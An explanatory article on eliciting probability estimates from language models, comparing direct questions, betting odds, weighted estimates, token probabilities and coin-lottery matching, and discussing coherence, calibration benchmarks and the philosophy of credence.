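# Eliciting Probability Estimates from Language Models: Direct Questions, Coin Lotteries and Coherence across Nested Bets

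## What it means for a language model to give a probability

Probability elicitation means getting a forecaster to reveal how likely they think something is. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed its methods for use with people. Researchers now apply them to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These networks learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and they write one token at a time.

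Suppose a user asks a chatbot how likely it is that at least 1 mm of rain will fall in Boston tomorrow. The model might answer with a phrase such as "fairly likely". If the user insists on a number, it might give 60%, which is its *stated probability*. The user can also offer the model a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if it rains, and the other is a *coin lottery*, which pays $100 with a known probability because fair coin flips settle it. A lottery that pays on heads wins half the time, and one that pays unless two flips both come up tails wins three-quarters of the time. If the model chooses the rain bet over the first lottery, and the second lottery over the rain bet, the simplest interpretation is that its probability for rain is between 50% and 75%. Further lotteries can narrow this range toward the *matching probability*, the chance of winning at which the model is indifferent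 between the two bets.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that people increasingly rely on language models for life decisions, and that many of these decisions depend on forecasts, such as the probability of a natural disaster or a fall in the stock market. Safety researchers need an independent measure of what a model believes to test whether it is lying, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believed otherwise.

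A model's phrase, number and choice may imply different probabilities. Phrases are vague. A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies of human readers and puts "somewhat likely" at 0.59 and "quite likely" at about 0.72, so "fairly likely" gives a reader only a rough range. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models read the same phrase as a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true, and this shift was much larger than in people.

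A model's bets may also be inconsistent with the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give the example of a model that gives an event a 60% probability but turns down a bet on it at 2:1. If the bet wins two points when the event happens and loses one when it does not, it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, and a player who cares only about average points should take it at any probability above one third. The 60% may play no part in the model's choices, or the model may use it but avoid risk, as many people do.

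### Events and the rules that connect them

An *event* is something that either happens or does not, described precisely enough that everyone can agree afterwards whether it happened. Its *complement* is the event that it does not happen. Two events are *nested* when one implies the other. For example, if at least 10 mm of rain falls, then at least 1 mm falls, so the 10 mm event is nested inside the 1 mm event.

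Probability theory places a few constraints on the numbers:

- The complement rule: the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1.
- *Monotonicity*: a narrower event cannot be more probable than a wider event that contains it.
- *Additivity*: if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Here are two invented sets of answers about tomorrow's rain.

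| Event | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 mm | 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 mm | 20% | 20% |
| At least 1 mm but less than 10 mm | 40% | 50% |
| Less than 1 mm | 40% | 35% |

Set A satisfies all the rules. Set B satisfies monotonicity, since 20% is below 60%, but violates additivity because the probabilities of the two ways of getting at least 1 mm add up to 70% rather than 60%. It also violates the complement rule, because 60% and 35% add up to 95% rather than 100%.

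A set of probabilities is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution yields every number in it. Set A is coherent and Set B is not. The first two questions alone would not reveal this difference, because they ask only about nested events. For nested events alone, coherence only requires monotonicity, meaning that the narrower event is never given a higher probability than the broader one, and both sets satisfy this. The additivity failure in Set B shows up only when the tester also asks about the slice in between.

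Failures like this occur in practice. Andrews and Sarkar asked models about a stock's next daily return, scaled by the standard deviation of its previous 60 daily returns. In one set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 and 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1. These sum to 0.7833, but the answer for the combined range, −1 to 1, was 0.8167.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking calibration requires a record of what happened, whereas checking coherence requires only the forecaster's answers and the logical relations among the events. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can have either property without the other.

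Probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster assigns 1 to every event that includes this outcome and 0 to every event that excludes it, which makes the probabilities perfectly coherent but useless.

The reverse case takes a little construction. Suppose rain falls on 60 of 100 odd-numbered dates and on 60 of 100 even-numbered dates. On odd dates a forecaster gives rain 60% and no rain 50%. On even dates the same forecaster gives rain 50% and no rain 40%. Now sort the forecasts by number:

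- The 60% forecasts are rain on odd dates, and 60 of 100 come true.
- The 50% forecasts are no rain on odd dates (40 of 100) and rain on even dates (60 of 100), so 100 of 200 come true.
- The 40% forecasts are no rain on even dates, and 40 of 100 come true.

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but incoherent every day, because the two probabilities sum to 110% on odd dates and 90% on even ones.

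### Answers and beliefs

When a person says there is a 60% chance of rain and takes an umbrella, most of us assume the number reflects a state of mind. Philosophers call this state a *credence*, a degree of confidence in a proposition. Whether language models have credences is disputed, and part of the dispute is about what the word means.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two readings of "credence". On the mentalist reading, a credence is a real psychological state that, together with the agent's desires, causes behaviour. On the behaviourist reading, common in economics, an observer constructs credences from an agent's choices. If the choices satisfy certain rationality conditions, the observer can describe the agent as maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much it values the outcomes) with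 some particular set of probabilities. On this reading, those probabilities are the agent's credences, and there is no further fact about an inner state to discover.

The behaviourist tradition goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose method Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, reconstructs. Find a best outcome, a worst outcome and a middle one, such that the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a bet that pays the best if the event happens and the worst if not. Then

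p(event) = [u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)],

where u is the agent's utility. If the middle outcome lies 60% of the way up from worst to best, the probability is 60%. The method requires an agent that maximises expected utility and an observer who has already measured those utilities. Real people often violate the first condition, and Neth finds it implausible that they therefore lack probabilities.

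Neth builds instead on an idea from the statistician Leonard Savage, which is to let an agent choose which of two events would win it the same prize. An agent that chooses rain treats rain as the more probable event. This method needs no utility scale and assumes only that the agent likes the prize and wants it on the likelier event. The coin lottery makes the same kind of comparison, using coin flips as one of the two events. Neth also suggests a middle position, that an agent's judgments about which events are more probable are psychologically real, while the exact numbers are a device for representing those judgments. On that view, a model could have a real ordering of events by probability without containing an exact value such as 60%.

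### Can anyone measure a model's credences?

Keeling and Street think that researchers who report a model's confidence mostly mean it in the mentalist sense, because they support their claims with the model's reported confidence and repeated answers, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices. Such claims are open to doubt because models may not have credences at all, and even if they do, the usual methods may fail to find them.

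Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They give little weight to a model's own reports of confidence, because training on human text teaches a model to imitate how people report confidence. They are more interested in probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, which suggests that the network contains information about truth, though not necessarily as a degree of confidence.

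One of the three techniques they doubt is asking the model for a number. A model generates text by sampling at random from its token probabilities, so the number it gives is one of several it could have given. Even a model with a definite credence would report it correctly only by chance.

Another is to put the same question many times and count. If "yes" comes back 95 times in 100, the researcher infers a credence of about 95%. But the count depends on settings that the user controls, above all the temperature, T. The network computes a raw score x for each token and converts the scores to probabilities by

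p(token k) = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T).

If a model gives "yes" three times the probability of "no" at temperature T = 1, and we ignore all other tokens, it answers "yes" 75% of the time. With the same weights, it answers "yes" 90% of the time at T = 0.5, where the odds are nine to one, and about 63% of the time at T = 2. Keeling and Street allow that T = 1, typically the training value, is a non-arbitrary choice, provided the sampling does not cut off improbable tokens. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should track a credence.

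The last technique is to read the token probabilities directly. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues defend a version of it in *Are language models rational?* (2024). On their version, the model is asked whether p is the case, and its credence in p is the total probability of all assenting answers ("yes", "yeah") divided by the total probability of all assenting and dissenting answers. If assenting answers have a total probability of 0.60 and dissenting answers 0.20, with the rest going to evasions, the credence is 0.60 / 0.80 = 75%.

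Keeling and Street reject this formula because "probably" and "unlikely" also express attitudes to the proposition, and no obvious rule combines a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude hedged answers, arguing that how strongly a model believes something is a separate question from whether its hedging matches that strength. That is a fair reason for the exclusion, but it does not address Keeling and Street's other objection, that rewording the question changes the token probabilities and there is no basis for treating one wording as the right one.

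Keeling and Street's list does not include choices between bets. These choices are closer to the evidence a behaviourist would ask for, but they avoid only some of the doubts, because a model's choice, like its other answers, is sampled text that changes with temperature and wording.

Smolin and Wilder study models' behaviour. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. Some prompts asked for probabilities and others for decisions, including bets. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could link the two kinds of answer. It could for highly capable models, with predictions of held-out answers reaching concordance scores of roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5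 is chance and 1 means that the predictions rank the answers perfectly. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

This is good evidence that stated probabilities carry information about what capable models will choose. It doesn't settle the mentalist question because, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

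A further question is who would hold the belief. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, a passive function from text to token probabilities, but more apt once the model is part of a system that does something. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, assigns "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to a conversation. Smolin and Wilder collected some relevant data by having two models reason about a case several times and drawing several probabilities from each line of reasoning. Which line of reasoning a model followed typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case. If beliefs belong to conversations, conflicting answers from two conversations do not necessarily show that any one believer is inconsistent.

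### What a coherence test measures without beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which no norm of rationality applies. In their view, a model that has only learned to predict text is arational, because the text contradicts itself and a model that predicts it well will reproduce the contradictions. Training the model for truthfulness makes norms of rationality apply to it, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. They also treat the complement rule as a norm that a model can fail to meet, so they leave it out of their definition of credence.

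Andrews and Sarkar's coherence test applies even if models have no beliefs, because they treat coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. The answers are coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. A user can then treat them as if they came from a single forecaster, though that forecaster may be very inaccurate. If no distribution could have produced them, there is a Dutch book, a set of bets at the model's own probabilities on which it would lose money whatever happens.

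Incoherent probabilities are less accurate than they could be. Say an event planner asks a model for the probability of rain and gets 70%, asks for the probability of no rain and gets 50%, and scores each number by its squared distance from the truth (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). The total error is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if it rains and 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if it stays dry. Replacing the pair with 60% and 40% would lower these errors to 0.32 and 0.72. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that scores better however things turn out, and this applies whether or not a mind produced the numbers.

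A tester must decide which answers should be consistent with each other. Andrews recommends fixing one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Andrews and Sarkar keep the role fixed and use *separate-context queries*, in which each question goes to a new session without access to the other answers. They chose separate sessions to mimic ordinary use, where users ask a model different questions in sessions with no shared context.

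## Asking for a probability directly, in words or numbers

The quickest way to elicit a probability is to ask for it. The tester describes an event, chooses a format for the reply and applies a rule that converts the reply into a number. The reply can be a phrase, a percentage, betting odds or several weighted estimates. The tester can also ignore the reply's wording and read the probability the model assigns to its answer tokens.

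Whatever the format, the prompt must make clear what the probability is about. "How likely is rain tomorrow?" is about an event, but "Will it rain tomorrow, and how confident are you in your answer?" is about whether the model's own answer is correct, so a reply of "no, 80%" means a 20% chance of rain. Many studies ask language models how confident they are in their answers because researchers can score quiz answers immediately with an answer key, but can't score a forecast until the outcome is known.

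### Verbal scales

A prompt for a verbal scale might read:

> How likely is it that at least 1 mm of rain will fall in Boston tomorrow? Reply with one of these phrases: impossible, very unlikely, unlikely, even chance, likely, very likely, certain.

The tester then needs a table that converts phrases to probabilities. A table based on how people interpret the phrases gives the probability a human reader would infer from the reply. To estimate the probability a phrase corresponds to in the model's own usage, the tester can ask the same model for a number in a separate session, or infer one from the model's choices between lotteries, as the next section explains.

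*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, published in August 2026, built such tables for 19 models, from small open models such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received each of 11 phrases ten times and had to reply with a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, because some models in early trials gave higher numbers to less likely events. The human benchmark came from Mosteller and Youtz, who pooled 20 studies of how people translate such phrases into numbers.

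On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other phrases higher values than people did. The average values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models' values for these two words are about 5 points higher on average. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. People also disagree about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. Negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" showed an extra upward shift of only about 2 points under one prompt and no significant extra shift under another.

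These results concern how models interpret phrases. If models use the same values to choose phrases, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will infer a lower probability than the model meant. To test whether they do, the researchers gave a model a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a fresh query what number that phrase stands for. The *round-trip error* is the distance between the two numbers.

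A model that always gave 50 as its final number would miss by 25 points on average. Even a perfectly consistent model that used only k evenly spaced values would miss by 25/k points on average, or 2.5 points for ten values. GPT-5.5 missed by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, so a phrase from either model is a fairly good guide to the number behind it. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, and the final numbers from one of them, Mistral-7B, had no statistically detectable relation to the starting ones.

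Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers more stable but did not remove the upward shift. It also caused new mistakes. In at least one trial, GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. In several trials, gpt-oss-20b mistakenly estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing, so it gave "almost certain" a value of 1.

A short list of phrases is too coarse for most coherence tests, even with a good table for converting phrases to numbers. If a model can choose only between "even chance" and "likely", its answers cannot show whether its probabilities for the two parts of an event add up to its probability for the whole.

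### Percentages

A percentage avoids the conversion table:

> What is the probability that at least 1 mm of rain will fall in Boston tomorrow? Give one number between 0 and 100, where 0 means it certainly will not happen and 100 means it certainly will.

The tester divides the reply by 100 to get a probability. Replies vary between sessions, so it is better to ask in several fresh sessions and average the results.

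Research on such questions grew rapidly in 2022 and 2023. According to Nel's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better calibrated on factual questions, and Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that stated confidence often diverged from token probabilities. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) note in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that Lin and colleagues (2022) trained models to express uncertainty in words. The models in those studies are several generations old, so the studies' figures are a poor guide to current models.

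When asked for a percentage, models often give round and extreme numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which most confidence reports fell between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 250 logic problems. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo reported 100% confidence in every answer but answered only 62% and 66% of the problems correctly.

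Rounding can create violations in coherence tests or hide them. Suppose a model's unrounded probabilities are 12% for each of two separate slices of an event and 24% for the whole event. Rounded to the nearest five, these become 10%, 10% and 25%, and additivity fails by 5 points. If the model's probabilities are 59% for a wide event and 61% for a narrower event inside it, both round to 60% and the answers pass the monotonicity test.

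Some small models often fail to give a number. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies under one wording of a sentiment-classification task, though it usually gave one under other wordings.

#### KalshiBench

Nel tested calibration with KalshiBench, which takes yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The test used 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the five models' training data ended. Nel prompted each model to be calibrated, reason about the question, answer yes or no, and give its confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes".

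Nel's main measure is the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, Nel sorts the stated probabilities into ten bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest error, at 0.120, and GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had the largest, at 0.395. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

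Another explanation is that GPT-5.2 was probably reporting confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". When it replied "no" with 95, the benchmark recorded a 95% probability of "yes". A model that follows the prompt should give a number below 50 whenever it answers "no", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave only one number below 50. The table compares the number of "no" answers with the number of replies below 50, both added up from Nel's tables.

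| Model | Calibration error | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 gave roughly as many low numbers as "no" answers, so part of its lead probably comes from interpreting the prompt as Nel intended. The average confidence figures avoid most of this problem because they appear to count 10% for "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". By that measure, all five models were still overconfident, Claude Opus 4.5 by about 5 points and the others by 9 to 16. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

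#### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, avoided the ambiguity by asking each model for the probability that its own answer was correct. They wrote 200 questions with four options each. Some were spatial puzzles or precise calculations, some asked for an exact word from a well-known book, and some asked about facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models from 2025 and early 2026 answered every question three times.

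The benchmark uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

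A good Brier score can come from accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 83% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76%, yet they had the same score because Claude's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Claude's expected calibration error was 0.069 and Gemini's was 0.086.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. This is evidence against Nel's conclusion that reasoning harms calibration, though it comes from one model family and from quiz questions. Calibrated confidence in quiz answers does not guarantee calibrated forecasts, and KalshiBench would be the better test of forecasts if its prompt were clearer.

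### Betting odds

A tester who wants odds should label both sides:

> Give fair odds on at least 1 mm of rain falling in Boston tomorrow. Write them as a:b, where a is the weight for rain and b is the weight against it.

If the odds for rain are a:b, the probability of rain is a / (a + b), so 3:1 means 75%. Without labels showing which number is for rain and which is against, 3:1 could also mean odds against rain, as bookmakers usually quote them, and the probability would be 25%.

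Pawitan and Holmes found this kind of confusion when they asked their three models for fair odds that their answers to causal-reasoning questions were correct. GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers and a mixture of higher and lower odds for the rest. Mistral Large 2 nearly always gave odds above 1. GPT-4 Turbo gave 1:1 for 22% of its answers and odds below 1 for the rest. Taken literally, GPT-4 Turbo's odds gave each answer at most a 50% chance of being right, although 71% of them were right.

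To compare the models, Pawitan and Holmes inverted all odds below 1, so that 1:3 became 3:1. This makes sense for a model's own answer to a yes/no question, since the model should have chosen the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. It would not work for an event such as rain, where the odds can correctly be below 1. Even after the inversion, higher odds were associated with higher accuracy only for GPT-4o.

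The prompt included a rule meant to encourage honest odds. The other person could either take the bet at the model's odds or force the model to take it, and so could profit if the odds were too high or too low. This rule would give a human bookmaker with money at stake a reason to be careful, but the models had nothing at stake and only had to write down odds. Odds obtained this way are therefore stated probabilities in another notation, not choices between bets.

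### Several weighted estimates

Instead of one number, the tester can ask for several:

> Give five estimates of the probability that at least 1 mm of rain will fall in Boston tomorrow. Next to each, write a weight for how plausible you find that estimate. The weights should add up to 1.

The answer is the weighted average,

p = Σ w_k p_k / Σ w_k,

where p_k is an estimate and w_k its weight. If the estimates are 20%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 95%, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 59.5%. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects for models that ignore the instruction to make them add up to 1.

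Jhang tested whether this format reduces extreme answers without making models less responsive to evidence. Each item described a situation and a statement about it. In separate sessions, a model estimated the statement's probability with and without an additional sentence, which a person had written to make the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

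The table gives the results for three models. An answer counts as extreme if it is at most 5% or at least 95%. Movement is the average change in the expected direction, in percentage points.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
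| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |

Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations that Jhang tested formally. The effect on movement ranged from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 0.5. In Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the five-estimate format also made more answers move in the wrong direction. For Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong-way moves after a supporting sentence rose from 14% to 34%.

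Averaging itself causes some of the reduction in extreme answers, since one middling estimate with a moderate weight can pull the average away from 0 or 100. When Jhang used only the estimate with the highest weight, Qwen3-8B moved by 14.0 points instead of 10.7. In 14 of the 15 configurations, this top estimate moved most, followed by the weighted average and then the unweighted average, so the weights seem to be informative.

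Jhang's experiment cannot show whether the format that produced fewer extreme answers was better calibrated, because its items have an expected direction of change but no correct probability. Jhang also describes a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one, improved calibration on two question sets and worsened it on a third.

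### Token probabilities

The tester can also ask for a one-word answer and look at the model's probabilities for that word:

> Will at least 1 mm of rain fall in Boston tomorrow? Answer "yes" or "no".

The software reads the probabilities that the first token of the reply is "yes" or "no", and the tester divides the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two, as in Hofweber and colleagues' formula. This requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

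Calibration results can change greatly if the probability of the chosen answer isn't divided by the total for all valid answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated calibration errors both ways for five models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and the two versions differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B on a sentiment test, the error was 0.891 without the division and 0.066 with it.

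Probabilities are also harder to measure when a model reasons before answering. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the five models to think step by step, many replies began with a word such as "The" or "Looking", so a program that checked only the first character marked them wrong. Average accuracy on a science quiz appeared to drop from 80% to 14%, but reading the answer from the end of the reply restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. A program that measures probabilities at the first token would also be measuring in the wrong place. Measuring them after the reasoning solves only part of the problem, because the reasoning may already have settled the answer. Pawitan and Holmes point out that the words before a "yes" can fully justify an extremely high probability for "yes", but that it is unclear how to account for the probabilities of those words.

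Even with perfect access, the chance that a model writes a word can differ from its probability for the event. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, someone who has to guess the colour of a random marble should say "red" every time, although the chance of red is barely above one half. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o assigned 99.7% to "red" in this example. A model that always writes its best guess would do the same, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model's own probability for red was about 50%.

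Other models in the experiment did not even make the best guess. Regardless of the numbers, GPT-4o mini often chose the colour that came first in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B the one that came second. Lovering and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Van Koevering and Kleinberg in which models asked to predict coin flips favoured heads and whichever side came first in the prompt.

A model asked to flip a coin might write "heads" in 80 of 100 sessions but still reply "50%" every time someone asks for the probability of heads. That reply would be a better measure of what it thinks about the coin. Training could also teach a model to write "heads" and "tails" equally often without teaching it anything about probability. Lovering and colleagues argue that token probabilities should match the chances described in a prompt, partly because a model that always recommends the same one of many equally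 good restaurants is unfair to the others. That is a sensible goal for a model that has to make random choices, but it is separate from finding out what probability the model assigns. A tester who uses coin lotteries should therefore state the chance of winning in the prompt and settle the flips with an outside random-number generator instead of asking the model to flip the coin.

In the marble and coin examples, the prompt specifies the chances. When a model is unsure which answer to a factual question is correct, its token probabilities can be quite informative, sometimes more so than its stated confidence.

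### Confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two measures. A model first answered a multiple-choice question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence by choosing one of ten labels or a number from 0 to 100. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to replace it with "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it rated its confidence.

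Kumaran then measured how well the confidence rating predicted the decision and whether the answer was correct. For the decision, the measure is the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen withdrawn one. For correctness, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the rating predicts no better than chance. Four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, each answered two sets of questions.

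Confidence ratings predicted commitment better than correctness, by a median of 0.13 for labels and 0.20 for numbers. The figure for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on one question set, where more than 98% of its ratings were 100. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02. They also separated correct answers from wrong ones better, scoring 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the numerical ratings. Kumaran reports a similar pattern in the confidence ratings of four reasoning models.

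The ratings might predict commitment better than correctness simply because they are noisy estimates of correctness, and the model commits whenever the estimate is high enough. The decision would then depend on the same noise as the rating. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted commitment but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. This supports Kumaran's view that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand by an answer. However, the test assumes that token probabilities capture all of the model's evidence about correctness, and they may miss some of it.

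Kumaran's result fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that the probabilities capable models state predict their choices well. It also means that agreement between a model's stated probability and its later choice is weak evidence that the probability is accurate, since both could depend on the same mistaken confidence.

### Choosing a format

For most purposes a percentage is the best starting point, because it is easy to collect and fine-grained enough for coherence tests. The other formats are useful when a tester wants to study how people will understand a reply, reduce extreme answers or check a stated number against another measure.

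| Format | Cost | Needs | Main distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal scale | One short reply, plus queries to build a conversion table | A fixed list of phrases | Vague meanings and coarse steps; models interpret most phrases as more probable than people do |
| Percentage | One short reply per session, ideally in several sessions | A defined scale and a clear statement of what the number refers to | Round and extreme numbers; overconfidence |
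| Betting odds | One short reply | Labels for both sides of the odds | Reversed odds; frequent 1:1 answers in some models |
| Five weighted estimates | One longer reply | A strict format and a check on the weights | Answers closer to the middle; weaker response to evidence in some models |
| Answer tokens | One token, with no need for repeated sampling | Access to token probabilities and a fixed set of answers | Near-certainty for a best guess; sensitivity to wording, normalisation and earlier reasoning |

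## Finding the coin lottery a model treats as equal to an event

To find a model's matching probability for an event, a tester offers it a bet on the event and a series of coin lotteries, all for the same prize. Because the prizes are equal, the tester doesn't need to know how much the model values them or whether it avoids risk. Let P(E) be the model's probability for the event E, x the prize, p the lottery's chance of winning and u the model's utility function. A model that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the bets when

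P(E)u(x) + (1 − P(E))u(0) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)u(0).

Subtracting the right side from the left gives

(P(E) − p)(u(x) − u(0)) = 0.

If winning is better than not winning, u(x) − u(0) is not zero, so the bets are equally good exactly when p = P(E).

Asking for a price lacks this advantage. Suppose someone gives rain a 60% chance and values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth 10 units. A bet that pays $100 if it rains is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 units, the same as $36 for certain. An observer who treated the price as a percentage of the prize would put the person's probability at 36%. The same person would be indifferent between the rain bet and a coin lottery with a 60% chance of paying $100, because the square root affects both bets equally.

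The argument also works for some agents that do not maximise expected utility. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, applies it to a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent multiplies the gain from winning by a decision weight r(p) instead of the probability of winning, p. Neth's example is Bob, who thinks a coin is fair but would pay only 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads. If he values money linearly, his decision weight for a one-half chance is 0.1, and Ramsey's ratio formula would wrongly put his probability for heads at 10%. A matching lottery avoids this mistake because decision weights always rise with probability, so r(P(E)) equals r(p) only if P(E) equals p.

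Both versions of the argument assume that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. They also assume that the agent has no *ambiguity attitude*, which is a liking or dislike for bets whose probabilities are unknown. The next section discusses ambiguity attitudes.

### From Ramsey's half to the probability wheel

Frank Ramsey used a comparison of this kind in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He needed an event of probability one half before he could measure utilities, so he had to find one without knowing them. Take a better outcome b and a worse outcome w. One bet gives b if the event happens and w if it does not, and the other bet swaps the outcomes. If an agent with probability q for the event is indifferent between them, then

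q·u(b) + (1 − q)u(w) = q·u(w) + (1 − q)u(b),

which is true only when q = 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* includes the condition that the event be "ethically neutral", meaning that the agent does not care about it for its own sake. A coin flip normally meets this condition, but rain might not if the agent is a farmer in a drought.

Neth extends Ramsey's idea from one half to every fraction and calls the result the *method of fair lotteries*. The method uses a lottery with n tickets, exactly one of which wins. If the agent doesn't care which ticket carries the prize, it must consider all the tickets equally probable, so each has probability 1/n and any k of them together have probability k/n. An agent that is indifferent between a bet on rain and a bet on 3 tickets out of 8 therefore gives rain a probability of 3/8. If no fraction matches exactly, the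 tester can find one lottery slightly worse than the bet on the event and another slightly better, then narrow the gap between them.

Decision analysts turned the comparison into an interview technique. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, described how their group at the Stanford Research Institute extracted probabilities from people's judgments. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, called the *probability wheel* one of the most useful tools they had found. It is a disk with a blue sector, an orange sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer might offer an expert a choice between $100 if next year's budget stays below a certain figure and $100 if the pointer lands on orange after a spin. The interviewer adjusts the orange sector until the expert has no preference. The orange share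 of the disk is then the expert's probability that the budget will stay below that figure.

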